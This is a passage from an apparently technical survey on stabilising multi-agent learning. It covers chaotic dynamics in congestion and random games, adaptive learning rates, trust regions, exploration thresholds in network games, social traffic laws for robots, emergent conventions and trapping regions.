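A single number, $x$, describes these drivers completely. In continuous time, $x$ can't cycle or become chaotic, because it would have to pass back through values where it was moving the other way. When drivers learn in daily steps, $x$ can jump over the equilibrium, and if the two roads differ, the jumps can become chaotic.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) demonstrates this with just two drivers who start with identical strategies. Its version of the rule multiplies a weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^c$, which is equivalent but puts the learning rate on a different scale. On equal roads with an extreme learning rate, each driver's probability of taking road one swings between about 86% and 14%. When road two costs 40% more per car and the learning rate is still more extreme, that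 probability can cycle through roughly 42%, 99.9% and 83%. The drivers would seldom follow this cycle for long, because small deviations from it grow. But its existence shows that the rule is chaotic here, because Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous rule for a single number has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length and is chaotic.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that any two roads with different costs per car produce chaos in Li and Yorke's sense once there is enough traffic. This means that any two starting points in some uncountable set lead to paths that come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. If road one takes 0.6 minutes per thousand cars and road two takes 1.4, 70% of drivers use road one at equilibrium. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, traffic on these roads stops settling when $N$ passes about 48. As $N$ rises further, a two-day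 cycle gives way to a four-day cycle and eventually to chaos. The averages stay at equilibrium throughout. Similar results hold for more than two roads, for costs that rise faster than traffic and for drivers who differ from one another.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the instability is peculiar to multiplicative weights by studying a family of rules that includes it. In each, drivers choose the strategy that minimises $\varepsilon$ times their total past travel time plus a penalty for extreme strategies, and the rules differ only in the penalty. For every penalty in a broad class, enough traffic leads to chaos if the roads are unequal and to a two-day swing if they are equal.

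They also found that testing stability only near the equilibrium, as the calculation with $d$ did, can miss unstable behavior elsewhere. The test is reliable under multiplicative weights. But under one specially built penalty, drivers who start near the equilibrium return to it, even though chaotic paths exist in the same game. In simulations, drivers who started far from equilibrium sometimes ended up in repeating cycles or chaos, depending on the amount of traffic. Designers should therefore test an unfamiliar learning rule with large disturbances as well as small ones.

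Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that a linear rule, which multiplies each weight by $1-\varepsilon c$ instead of $(1-\varepsilon)^c$, always converges in congestion games with any number of drivers, even if the drivers have different learning rates. Textbooks treat the two rules as nearly interchangeable. With two equal roads, the even split is unstable if one extra unit of cost lowers the logarithm of a road's weight by more than 8. The original rule lowers it by 10, and the linear rule by only about 4 near the even split.

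The guarantee for the linear rule has one condition, that $1-\varepsilon c$ must stay positive for the highest cost that could ever occur. This limits how fast agents can change. If costs grow with the number of drivers, the highest permitted $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion. For 60,000 drivers on the two equal roads, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $1/60$.

### Learning rates that adapt

A fixed cap may slow learning more than necessary much of the time, so researchers have looked for learning rates that adjust themselves. In one well-known scheme, "win or learn fast", an agent learns slowly when it is winning and fast when it is losing. It is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent than its equilibrium strategy would.

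In matching pennies, each player moves away from the even mix whenever it is winning and back towards it whenever it is losing. If players learn more slowly when winning than when losing, their strategies spiral in towards the even mix instead of circling it endlessly. For very small steps near the even mix, learning twice as fast when losing as when winning cuts the distance to it by about 29% every quarter-turn and by 75% over a full turn.

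Bowling and Veloso used this scheme to stabilise learning in all games with two players and two actions each, according to *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023). But the agent has to know its own equilibrium strategy, which restricts the scheme to small games. Later variants drop that requirement, but the support for them is mostly experimental. One of them is WoLF-PHC, which fell short in some of Bauer and colleagues' experiments.

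Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues therefore asked whether adaptive learning rates help in a large population. Their drivers use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads. They keep a running average of the cost difference between the roads, weighting each day by that day's learning rate, and use this average to set the next rate. The rule is meant to take large steps when the roads look alike, to find out more, and smaller steps when one road is clearly better. The rate stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

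By the theorem, the system is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense if the roads are unequal and the minimum rate is above a threshold that depends on the roads. The proof can't use the three-step cycle, because the rule now changes from day to day. Instead, it uses the running average, which tends to zero from any start with drivers on both roads. The learning rate therefore approaches a constant, and the drivers eventually behave almost like drivers with that fixed rate.

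This shows a weakness in the intended rule. The roads look alike on average even when traffic swings widely from day to day, so the drivers treat large steps as safe and move towards their highest rate. A rule that responded to the size of the daily swings might do better.

The theorem shows that varying the learning rate among high values does not prevent chaos. It doesn't cover equal roads or schemes that let the rate fall towards zero. It also doesn't show that a typical starting split of drivers leads to chaos, since a split that starts near a chaotic path may soon move away from it. In one simulated case, with a learning rate about three times that at which the equilibrium loses stability, the long-run outcome could be either a repeating cycle or chaos. When 20% of drivers started on road one, the adaptive drivers ended up in chaos, while drivers who used the same final rate from the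 outset ended up in the cycle.

Later research has mostly found more unstable cases. A revised version of the paper cites *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) for chaos among agents that differ from one another, and *Risk-sensitive learning in population games under extreme events* (2026) for chaos under multiplicative weights. Exploration may prevent chaos here too, as the title of *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (2024) suggests.

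### Capping the change in behaviour, and taking turns

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the agent's strategy, and the learning rate controls how far the network's internal numbers move. A small move can cause a large change in behaviour, so trust-region methods limit the change in behaviour directly. Trust region policy optimisation keeps each new strategy within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old one. Proximal policy optimisation, a simpler and widely used method, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

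If the 60,000 drivers still use $\varepsilon=0.1$ but none may change their probability of taking road one by more than 5 percentage points a day, traffic still doesn't settle, because the even split is as unstable as before. But traffic ends up within about 3.5 percentage points of an even split, and the average journey stays within 0.2 minutes of 30. The cap reduces a severe swing to a negligible one. Play is then stable in the sense that it stays inside a known region, which for a traffic planner is nearly as good as convergence.

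In the usual theory behind trust regions, a small enough update won't make the agent worse off. Like other single-agent guarantees, this one can fail when all agents update at once, because each agent evaluates its update against the others' current strategies, which are about to change.

Taking turns deals with this more directly. If the 60,000 drivers form two equal groups that revise their strategies on alternate days, only half of them respond to each day's traffic, so the deviation is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon N/4$ instead of $1-\varepsilon N/2$. With $\varepsilon N=6$, this factor is $-0.5$, and the swings die out. At a given learning rate, using two groups doubles the number of drivers there can be before the swings persist.

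The strictest limit is to let only one agent move at a time. Palaiopanos and colleagues note that congestion games then always converge if each move benefits the driver who makes it, but that convergence is not guaranteed when two or more drivers move at once. One-at-a-time moves converge because congestion games are potential games, which means that whenever one driver switches to a quicker road, a single shared total falls by exactly the time that driver saves. The total can't fall forever, so the switching eventually stops.

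Agents that all receive the same reward are in the same position, with the reward itself as the shared total. If they update in turn, and each update really does raise the reward while the others hold still, the reward never goes down. That makes turn-taking with trust regions attractive for teams of robots or game-playing agents with a common score. The guarantee has several limits:

- It needs the turns. If two drivers meet with one keeping left and the other right, and both switch, they are still on a collision course.
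- It needs accurate estimates of whether an update helps, and deep learning agents have only samples to go on.
- The team can still stop at a poor outcome that no agent can improve by itself.
- It doesn't carry over to agents whose interests conflict. In matching pennies, players who take turns can go on switching sides for ever.

Competing firms' agents are usually in that last position. For them, a trust region limits how much can change between updates but doesn't guarantee that learning settles or that anyone ends up better off. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues report that "win or learn fast" heuristics have made proximal policy optimisation more stable in small games, but that very little is known about such techniques with many agents.

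### Adapting late

All these limits make agents slower to respond when conditions really change. Suppose roadworks triple the time each thousand cars adds to a journey on road one. With 60,000 drivers split evenly, road one now takes 90 minutes and road two takes 30, so the average journey takes 60. At the new equilibrium, only a quarter of the drivers use road one, and everyone takes 45 minutes. The table compares three fixed learning rates, all safe before the roadworks.

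| Learning rate | What happens after the roadworks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The share on road one never settles, and swings between about 40% and 10%. The average journey takes 51 minutes. |
| 0.01 | The share comes within one point of 25% in 5 days. |
| 0.001 | The share comes within one point of 25% in about 62 days. |

The slowest drivers take two months to reach an arrangement that the middle group reaches within a week. The roadworks also make travel times more sensitive to traffic, which lowers the highest safe value of $\varepsilon N$ from 4 to about 2.7, so the fastest drivers' rate is no longer safe. A cap set for normal conditions can therefore make some agents respond too slowly to an emergency and still be too loose to keep the others steady during it.

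A cap on daily change delays drivers in the same way. If they can shift by only one percentage point a day, moving from 50% to 25% takes at least 25 days, even if the jam is obvious.

Chotibut and colleagues make a related objection to theories that rely on very small steps, which is that agents hardly learn when the learning rate is small enough. They cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and EXP3, a variant for agents that see only the result of their own choice, failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy selection. Appavoo and colleagues blamed EXP3's poor results on slow stabilisation, which is a problem for phones that need a good connection right away.

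## Limits on who interacts with whom, in networks of many agents

The behavior of drivers choosing between the same two roads becomes harder to stabilize as their number grows, because each driver affects all the others. Games with random payoffs show a similar pattern when every agent plays every other. Later work on networks suggests that stability depends less on the size of the group than on how many others affect each agent. If so, a designer could keep a very large group stable by limiting the links between agents, though they would coordinate somewhat less well.

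### Random games with more players

Galla and Farmer found widespread chaos in two-player games with random payoffs. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, they and James Sanders extended the analysis to any number of players, $p$, with each player's payoff depending on what all the others do. They drew the payoffs from a bell curve and held them fixed while the players learned.

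They varied two parameters, $\Gamma$ and $\alpha/\beta$. $\Gamma$ sets how the players' payoffs from the same outcome are related. At $\Gamma=-1$ the payoffs add up to zero, at $\Gamma=0$ they are unrelated, and at $\Gamma=p-1$ all players receive the same payoff. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$, from the two-player study, acts like an exploration rate.

When $\alpha/\beta$ was high, play settled at the same rest point wherever it started. When it was low, the outcome depended on $\Gamma$. If the players' payoffs were positively related, play settled at one of several rest points, depending on where it started. If their payoffs were opposed, play usually became chaotic. In one game with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of an action varied over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$.

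The ratio needed for play to settle rose with the number of players. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that the boundary lies at

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}=\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $e\approx2.718$. This gives 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. The reason is that a small wobble in one player's strategy changes the payoffs of all the others, who adjust and send wobbles back. Each player receives wobbles from $p-1$ others. When payoffs are unrelated, these partly cancel, as independent errors do, so their combined size grows with the square root of $p-1$. Forgetting pulls each player back towards an even mix, and that pull has to grow at the same rate.

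Even when payoffs added up to zero, chaos was harder to prevent with more players. With two players, any forgetting prevented it, but with three or more, it persisted over a range of $\alpha/\beta$. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Leonardos and colleagues proved for competitive networks, which covers only games made up of separate two-player games.

The evidence for large groups is almost entirely theoretical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so the simulations in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* stopped at five players with four actions each. In those simulations, play settled at somewhat lower values of $\alpha/\beta$ than the theory predicts. The paper also covers only one family of learning rules.

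The result also depends on how players' sensitivity to differences in earnings changes with the size of the game. If the other players choose nearly at random, all of a player's actions earn nearly the same on average, and the differences shrink as players are added. With ten actions each, every extra player shrinks them by a factor of about three. Sanders and colleagues make the players more sensitive to compensate, so the result applies to players who keep reacting to smaller and smaller differences. Players with a fixed sensitivity would hardly respond in a very large game, and would settle more easily.

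### Games on a network

In most large systems, no agent deals directly with all the others. A warehouse robot has to avoid the robots near it, and a sensor exchanges readings with those in radio range. In a network game, an agent's payoff is the sum of what it earns in the two-player games with its neighbours:

$$u_k=\sum_{l\ \text{linked to}\ k}\mathbf x_k^{\top}A^{kl}\,\mathbf x_l$$

Here $\mathbf x_k$ is agent $k$'s strategy and $A^{kl}$ is the table of its payoffs against agent $l$. The product is agent $k$'s average payoff from its game against agent $l$.

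Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that the Q-learning dynamics reach the same quantal response equilibrium from every start if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

$$T_k>\tfrac12\,\sigma_I\,\|G\|_\infty$$

$G$ is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. $\|G\|_\infty$ is its largest row total, which is the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

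$\sigma_I$, the "intensity of identical interests", measures how much linked agents gain and lose together. Adding the two agents' payoffs for each outcome gives a combined table for their link. $\sigma_I$ is the largest factor by which any link's combined table, treated as a matrix, can stretch a vector. In matching pennies the two agents' payoffs cancel, so $\sigma_I=0$ and any positive exploration is enough. When two drivers choose a side of the road, the combined table has a 2 wherever their choices match and a 0 elsewhere, so $\sigma_I=2$.

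The total number of agents doesn't appear in the condition, and the proof shows why. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compares the effect of exploration with that of the links. For any two possible states of the group, $d_k$ is the difference between agent $k$'s strategies in the two.

- Exploration gives agent $k$ an incentive to close its gap, with a strength of at least $T_k|d_k|^2$.
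- A link between $k$ and $l$ can work against this with a strength of at most $\sigma_I|d_k||d_l|$, which is never more than $\tfrac12\sigma_I(|d_k|^2+|d_l|^2)$.

Half of each link's effect can be assigned to each of the two agents it connects. An agent with $n_k$ neighbours is then assigned at most $\tfrac12\sigma_I n_k|d_k|^2$, and its own exploration outweighs this if $T_k>\tfrac12\sigma_I n_k$. A new agent elsewhere in the network adds both links and exploration of its own, so the condition for agent $k$ stays the same. If every agent meets its condition, the game has only one rest point, and an earlier theorem guarantees that Q-learning reaches it.

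### A hundred agents in a ring, and a hundred all linked

Suppose that 100 agents form a ring, each linked to the agents on either side. The largest number of neighbours is 2, so exploration above $\sigma_I$ is enough. If every agent is instead linked to all 99 others, the condition requires exploration above $49.5\,\sigma_I$. Adding agents to the ring leaves its threshold unchanged, but each agent added to the fully linked group raises the threshold for that group.

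Hussain and colleagues also proved a less demanding condition for networks in which every link carries the same two-player game. It replaces the largest number of neighbours with the spectral norm of $G$, which is the largest factor by which multiplying by $G$ can lengthen a vector. The improvement is greatest in a star network, where one hub has many links and every other agent has one.

| 100 agents | Most links held by one agent | Exploration that is enough for any games | Exploration that is enough if all links carry the same game |
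|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | $\sigma_I$ | $\sigma_I$ |
| Star | 99 | $49.5\,\sigma_I$ | about $5\,\sigma_I$ |
| All linked | 99 | $49.5\,\sigma_I$ | $49.5\,\sigma_I$ |

The simulations used a three-action game based on a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley, in which another simple learning rule never settles. This game has $\sigma_I=2$, so the condition gives a threshold of 2 for a ring of 100 agents and 99 for a fully linked group of the same size. The measured thresholds followed the predicted pattern. As agents joined, the threshold stayed the same for the ring, rose linearly for the fully linked network, and rose more slowly for the star. A version of rock-paper-scissors with $\sigma_I=0.04$ needed much less exploration than Shapley's game.

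Agents lose nothing by exploring in either game, because both have an equilibrium at the even mix. For other games, Hussain and colleagues give a formula for how much an agent at the rest point could still gain by changing its strategy. The gain can't exceed about $0.28\,T$ with two actions or $0.46\,T$ with three. With three actions, the limit is almost 1 point at $T=2$ and about 46 points at $T=99$.

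To reduce the loss, one method starts with enough exploration to guarantee that play settles, then repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of whichever agent could gain most, stopping when play no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. But a central party has to observe all the agents and set their rates, which competing firms are unlikely to accept.

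The ring and the fully linked network differ partly because an agent playing 99 games has about fifty times as much to win or lose as an agent playing two. In Shapley's game, if one action earns a point more than another against every neighbour, the agent picks the better action 2.7 times as often as the other at $T=2$ in the ring and at $T=99$ in the full network. If agents cared about their average payoff per game rather than their total, they would need exploration above $\tfrac12\sigma_I$ in both networks.

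Limiting links therefore helps when payoffs add up across neighbours, for example when each collision lowers a robot's payoff by the same amount, and when the designer can't raise exploration to match. It also lets agents respond more strongly to each neighbour. If an action is one point better against a single neighbour and equal against the rest, then at the threshold an agent in the ring picks it 65% more often, while an agent in the full network picks it only 1% more often.

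### Typical games and random links

The condition has to hold for the worst possible game, so it may require far more exploration than most games need. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, studied typical games instead. Like Sanders and colleagues, they drew payoffs at random, but they did so separately for each link. They varied the correlation between linked agents' payoffs from fully opposed to unrelated, and gave every agent the same number of neighbours, $N_0$.

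To be stable, play must meet a condition that depends on each agent's number of neighbours, $N_0$, and not on the total number of agents. When payoffs are unrelated, the exploration rate at the boundary of stability is proportional to $\sqrt{N_0}$. A fully linked group of 100 therefore needs about seven times as much exploration as a ring, compared with almost fifty times in the worst case, because independent payoffs from many neighbours partly cancel. If agents averaged their payoffs instead of adding them, extra links would make typical games easier to stabilise.

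Unlike the earlier guarantee, this result shows that instability is likely when exploration is below the boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that play settles above it. The boundary is also exact only when agents have very many actions. In simulations, as predicted, one exploration rate was enough for play to settle in a ring of any size tested, while a fully linked network needed more exploration as agents joined. With 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, the ring settled at a rate of about 0.3 and the full network only at a much higher one. Each run of a random game lasted 75,000 steps, so Hussain and Belardinelli may have counted some runs that would have settled later as failures.

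Real networks are rarely as regular as a ring. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, considered networks in which each pair of agents has the same chance $q$ of being linked, independently of the other pairs. With $N$ agents, each has $d=(N-1)q$ neighbours on average. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the network's stretching factor is no more than

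$$d+\sqrt{2d(1-q)\ln\tfrac{2N}{\eta}}+\tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2N}{\eta}$$

For 100 agents with 10 neighbours each on average, the bound at 95% confidence is about 28, so exploration above $14\,\sigma_I$ is enough if all links carry the same game. The average number of neighbours accounts for 10 of the 28, and the rest allows for the chance that some agents have many more links than others. With 1,000 agents and the same average, the requirement rises to about $16\,\sigma_I$, because it depends on the number of agents only through its logarithm. If all 1,000 agents were linked to each other, the requirement would be $499.5\,\sigma_I$.

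In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where each pair of agents had a 5% chance of being linked, exploration rates below 2 were enough for more than 150 agents to settle. With a 75% chance, as few as 25 agents could fail to settle. The pattern was similar in games whose payoffs differed from link to link, which the theorem doesn't cover. Leonte and colleagues also simulated 200 agents in five communities, some more densely linked than others. The sparser communities settled at lower exploration rates, so a designer may be able to set a lower rate for some communities than the theorem requires.

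### Where the guarantee is weaker than it looks

A group of agents can converge without meeting the condition. When linked agents have identical payoffs, as drivers choosing a side of the road do, the network game is a potential game, so Q-learning always converges. Extra exploration only reduces the possible outcomes to one, which makes the drivers worse off.

If each driver has $d$ neighbours, "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" both survive as rest points as long as $T$ is below $d/2$. For two drivers, this is the threshold of 0.5 at which a convention disappears. In a ring, both conventions last until $T=1$, but the condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium requires $T$ above 2. In that equilibrium everyone picks a side at random, because left and right are interchangeable and a single equilibrium can't favour one over the other. A regulator who required a guarantee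 of uniqueness would therefore rule out both conventions.

Denser links make these conventions more robust. In a fully linked group of 100, they persist until $T=49.5$. Dense links make some groups chaotic but help others agree, so a limit on links should depend on the game the agents play.

All these theorems assume very small learning steps, as do the earlier results on exploration. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that with larger steps, learning can become chaotic even in a large, diverse population with strongly aligned interests, and that everyone can lose as a result.

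It can also be hard to tell which agents are linked, because a link exists wherever one agent's choice affects another's payoff, even if the two never communicate. The drivers choosing between two roads are all linked in this way, as are traders in one market. Cutting the message channels between such agents would leave almost all of these links in place.

The theorems also assume that the links stay fixed. If an agent gains and loses neighbours but never has too many at once, the group still moves towards an equilibrium at each moment, but that equilibrium may change whenever the links change. If links change faster than agents learn, the agents may never reach it. Agents built on the same language model may also act alike even if they are not linked, because they share training.

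### What sparse links cost

A ring is slow to pass things on. If agents tell their neighbours whatever they have just learned, news in a ring of 100 takes 50 steps to reach everyone, and in a fully linked group it takes one. Random links are a good compromise, because a few of them shorten most routes:

| 100 agents | Exploration that is enough if all links carry the same game | Steps for news to reach everyone |
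|---|---|---|
| Ring | $\sigma_I$ | 50 |
| Random links, 10 each on average | about $14\,\sigma_I$ | usually 3 or 4 |
| All linked | $49.5\,\sigma_I$ | 1 |

Sparse links can also prevent a group from agreeing. Suppose drivers in a ring explore at $T=0.2$, and one half of the ring has learned to keep left and the other half to keep right. Where the halves meet, one driver has a neighbour of each kind and chooses at random, while the drivers on either side follow their own half's convention 99% of the time. This arrangement is stable, so the ring can stay divided permanently. In a fully linked group, all drivers choose left with the same probability at every rest point, so a lasting split is impossible.

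A better convention spreads differently. Suppose that two drivers who both keep left now score 2 each, while two who both keep right still score 1, and that everyone currently keeps right. In each round, every driver picks the side that would have scored highest against its neighbours' last choices. In a ring, two adjacent drivers who switch to the left are enough to convert everyone. A driver with one neighbour keeping left and one keeping right does better by keeping left, so the group gains one driver at each end per round and takes over the ring in 49 rounds.

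In a fully linked group, the change takes a single round, but only if more than a third of the drivers switch together. If only two switched, they would switch back at once. Sparse links slow the spread of a good convention but allow it to start with very few agents.

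## Limits on which actions are allowed, with traffic laws for robots

Cutting links between agents works only where they can do without one another. Robots that share a building have to cross each other's paths, so their designers usually forbid certain moves in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call such rules social laws. An everyday example is keeping to the right, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

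A social law prevents most conflicts between robots beforehand and leaves the remaining planning to each robot's programmer. This falls between two extremes. In the first, a single programmer plans every robot's moves, which is unrealistic if a hundred people each program their own robot, as a Stanford project then intended. In the second, robots resolve conflicts as they arise by negotiating or appealing to a controller, but the controller may get more requests than it can handle.

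### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and a passing bay beside cell 3. One robot must get from cell 1 to cell 5, and another must get from cell 5 to cell 1. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Both robots can see the whole corridor, and each would need four steps if alone.

With no law, both robots set off and collide in cell 3 at the second step. A law that forbids a robot to move while another is in the corridor prevents the collision, but then neither robot ever moves. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) describes the same failure at a road junction. If agents may enter only when the crossing road is free, two that arrive together can wait forever.

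A workable law has three parts:

- The westbound robot must pull into the bay and stay there until the eastbound robot has passed.
- The eastbound robot must wait in cell 2 until the westbound robot is in the bay.
- Otherwise, each robot must keep moving towards its own goal.

| Step | Eastbound robot | Westbound robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 2 | cell 3 |
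| 3 | cell 2 | bay |
| 4 | cell 3 | bay |
| 5 | cell 4 | bay |
| 6 | cell 5 | cell 3 |
| 7 | cell 5 | cell 2 |
| 8 | cell 5 | cell 1 |

The trips take six and eight steps instead of four. The third part of the law is necessary even though both robots are trying to arrive, because without it the eastbound robot could legally stop in cell 2 permanently and leave the other stuck in the bay.

Shoham and Tennenholtz rule out such cases in their definition of a useful law. The designer lists the states that matter, such as the possible starting points and destinations. A law is useful if, for any two states on the list, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents legally do.

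Forbidding actions can give agents more control. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left may complete the turn or crash. Rules that bind the other drivers prevent the crash, but they also limit what the turning driver may do. The designer has to forbid enough actions to make plans reliable while leaving each agent a plan that works.

### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz applied the idea to robots on a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells, like the aisles of a warehouse. The robots receive destinations at random times and move one cell per step, but the first move after a stop takes longer and uses more energy. Three of their laws show how the best rule depends on what the robots can sense and how many there are. In the table, $t$ is the time a robot would need alone.

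| Law | Conditions | Time to reach a destination |
|---|---|---|
| All robots follow one winding route through every cell | No sensors needed | Up to about $n^2$ steps |
| Robots use one-way main roads, with separate rules inside the blocks between them | Robots sense adjacent cells, and their number is at most on the order of $\sqrt n$ | $t+2n$, plus terms that matter less on larger grids |
| Robots share a loop but choose their own path across the grid | No sensors needed, and fewer than $n$ robots | At most $4n$ |

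Under the first law, a robot on a 100-by-100 grid may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell next to it. Under the second law, main roads alternate in direction, robots take turns at junctions in order of arrival, and each robot may change direction only a few times before it enters a block. On a large grid, a trip of $n$ steps then takes about three times as long as it would for a robot on its own. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because waiting robots can switch off.

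Much of the delay comes from a required wait inside the blocks. If restarting takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, the designer can drop the wait, and trips take only about 50% longer than they would for a robot moving alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that better acceleration may be more useful than a sophisticated communication system.

The third law allows more robots but gives each less freedom. A robot with several errands may not finish them all in one crossing and may have to go round again.

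### How hard it is to find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law efficiently, but no known method finds a useful law efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The search gets harder as the number of states an agent can be in grows. Designers can tolerate a slow search if they only need to run it once, but it still limits how complicated the agents can be.

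The problem is easier in some special cases, such as when an agent's state consists of separate components. A robot's components might be its location, orientation and arm position. A computer can find a useful law efficiently if there are few components, each has only a few possible states, and only a few laws affect how each component changes.

Another case requires that few actions have any effect in a given state, and adds three conditions. The number of listed states must be fixed, there must be a plan between any two of them that always passes through the same sequence of states, and that plan must be very short. For an agent with a million states, "very short" means roughly five steps, up to a constant factor. If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again.

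Fitoussi and Tennenholtz cite a result by Onn and Tennenholtz that gives an efficient way to find a traffic law for any network that stays connected when any one junction closes. The corridor isn't such a network, because closing cell 3 cuts it in two.

### Minimal laws and simple laws

Several laws may be useful for the same robots, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz propose two ways to choose between them. A useful law is minimal, leaving agents as free as possible, if no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. It is simple, requiring agents to notice less, if no other useful law can merge some of the situations it treats differently.

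The two goals conflict when robots move around a ring of stations, one station at a time in either direction. The simplest law makes every robot move clockwise at every step. The robots need no sensors, but on a ring of 100 stations, a robot has to make 99 moves to reach the station just behind it.

A minimal law for the same ring has only two bans:

- A robot may not stay where it is if another robot is directly behind it, on the next station anticlockwise.
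- A robot may not move anticlockwise unless the two stations behind it are both free.

Under this law, a robot can often go back one station in a single move. In a crowd it may still have to go all the way round, because clockwise is the only direction that is always open. It also needs working sensors to know which moves are legal. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a country road, which may be safe by day but not at night, when drivers might not see an oncoming car in time.

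No useful law for the ring is both minimal and simple. The designer can simplify any law that distinguishes more than one kind of situation to "always move clockwise", but that law is not minimal because the designer can still relax it by letting robots rest when nobody is behind them.

One traffic law for robots on a grid requires them to move right along the bottom row, then up or left as they choose until they approach the top-left corner, and then return down the left edge. Each move up or left brings a robot exactly one step closer to that corner, so a robot that set out later can't catch up with an earlier one, and the robots don't need to see each other.

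Relaxing a law is also hard in general. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a useful law would stay useful if the designer lifted a single ban. They give an efficient method for two agents that each have a fixed plan. It permits every action that can't force the other agent off its plan, so the agents keep some freedom in case their goals change.

### Conventions that agents learn for themselves

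Some choices arise only after the designer has finished. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) imagine factory robots that have worked for five years when new parts arrive. Assembling the parts requires one of two attachment widgets, both invented after the robots were built. Either widget works, but robots that choose different ones incur a high conversion cost. The designer couldn't have written a law about the widgets, but could have given the robots a rule for learning from payoffs.

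In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, agents meet in random pairs, choose between two actions, and score 1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. Each agent adds up what each action has earned it over the period it remembers, and switches if the other action has the higher total. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, given enough time, the group is almost certain to settle on one action and will then keep to it.

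Learning takes time because an agent that starts with the wrong action can't change until it has met someone. Under any learning rule of this kind, the number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to $n\log n$ for $n$ agents. A group of 100 needs about 260 random meetings on average before everyone has taken part in at least one.

In simulations with 100 agents and 800 meetings, an average of 16 per agent, more than 85% of the agents agreed in about 75% of runs. That share of runs rose to 82% when agents cleared their memories after each switch. Forgetting also helped agents that updated rarely, because their old results reflected choices that others had since abandoned.

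The theorem also covers one version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents eventually learn to cooperate, but so slowly that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider the rule useless for most practical purposes. The theorem doesn't cover games in which both conventions have positive payoffs but one has a higher payoff, so it doesn't show that agents will find the better one. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* reports that reinforcement learners can develop conventions for resolving conflicts, but their stability and efficiency depend on the agents' payoffs.

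Learning also requires agents to miscoordinate, which a law avoids. That may be acceptable when the penalty is converting a widget, but robots in a corridor would have to learn by colliding.

### Regions that learning never leaves

A designer may not need agents to settle on one convention, as long as they stay away from dangerous behaviour. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, propose a way to check this in advance. Let $\mathbf x$ be all the agents' strategies together, $F(\mathbf x)$ the direction in which learning moves them and $\varepsilon$ the learning rate. A bounded set $R$, including its boundary, is a trapping region if

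$$\mathbf x+\varepsilon F(\mathbf x)\ \text{lies in the interior of } R\ \text{for every } \mathbf x \text{ in } R$$

Each step from inside the region then ends inside it, so learning can never leave. Play may still cycle or become chaotic inside it.

Checking every point in the region would take too long. When steps are small enough, the designer needs to check only the boundary, since strategies can't leave the region without first coming close to it. If the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each strategy, learning must raise any strategy at its lower limit and reduce any at its upper limit, whatever the other agents do inside the box.

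For example, suppose a designer wants both players of matching pennies to keep their probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. The first player is hardest to keep in this range when both probabilities are 0.8. The payoff from showing heads is then 1.2 higher than from showing tails, and exploration pulls the other way with strength $T\ln4$. Learning moves the first player's probability back into the range only if $T$ is above about 0.87. Without exploration, if both players start at 0.8, the first player's probability of heads rises out of the range to about 0.88.

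A box can fail the check even when learning is safe in the long run. In this game, any amount of exploration brings play to the even mix if the steps are small enough. A rounder region, bounded by one of the loops that play follows without exploration, would pass the check for any positive $T$.

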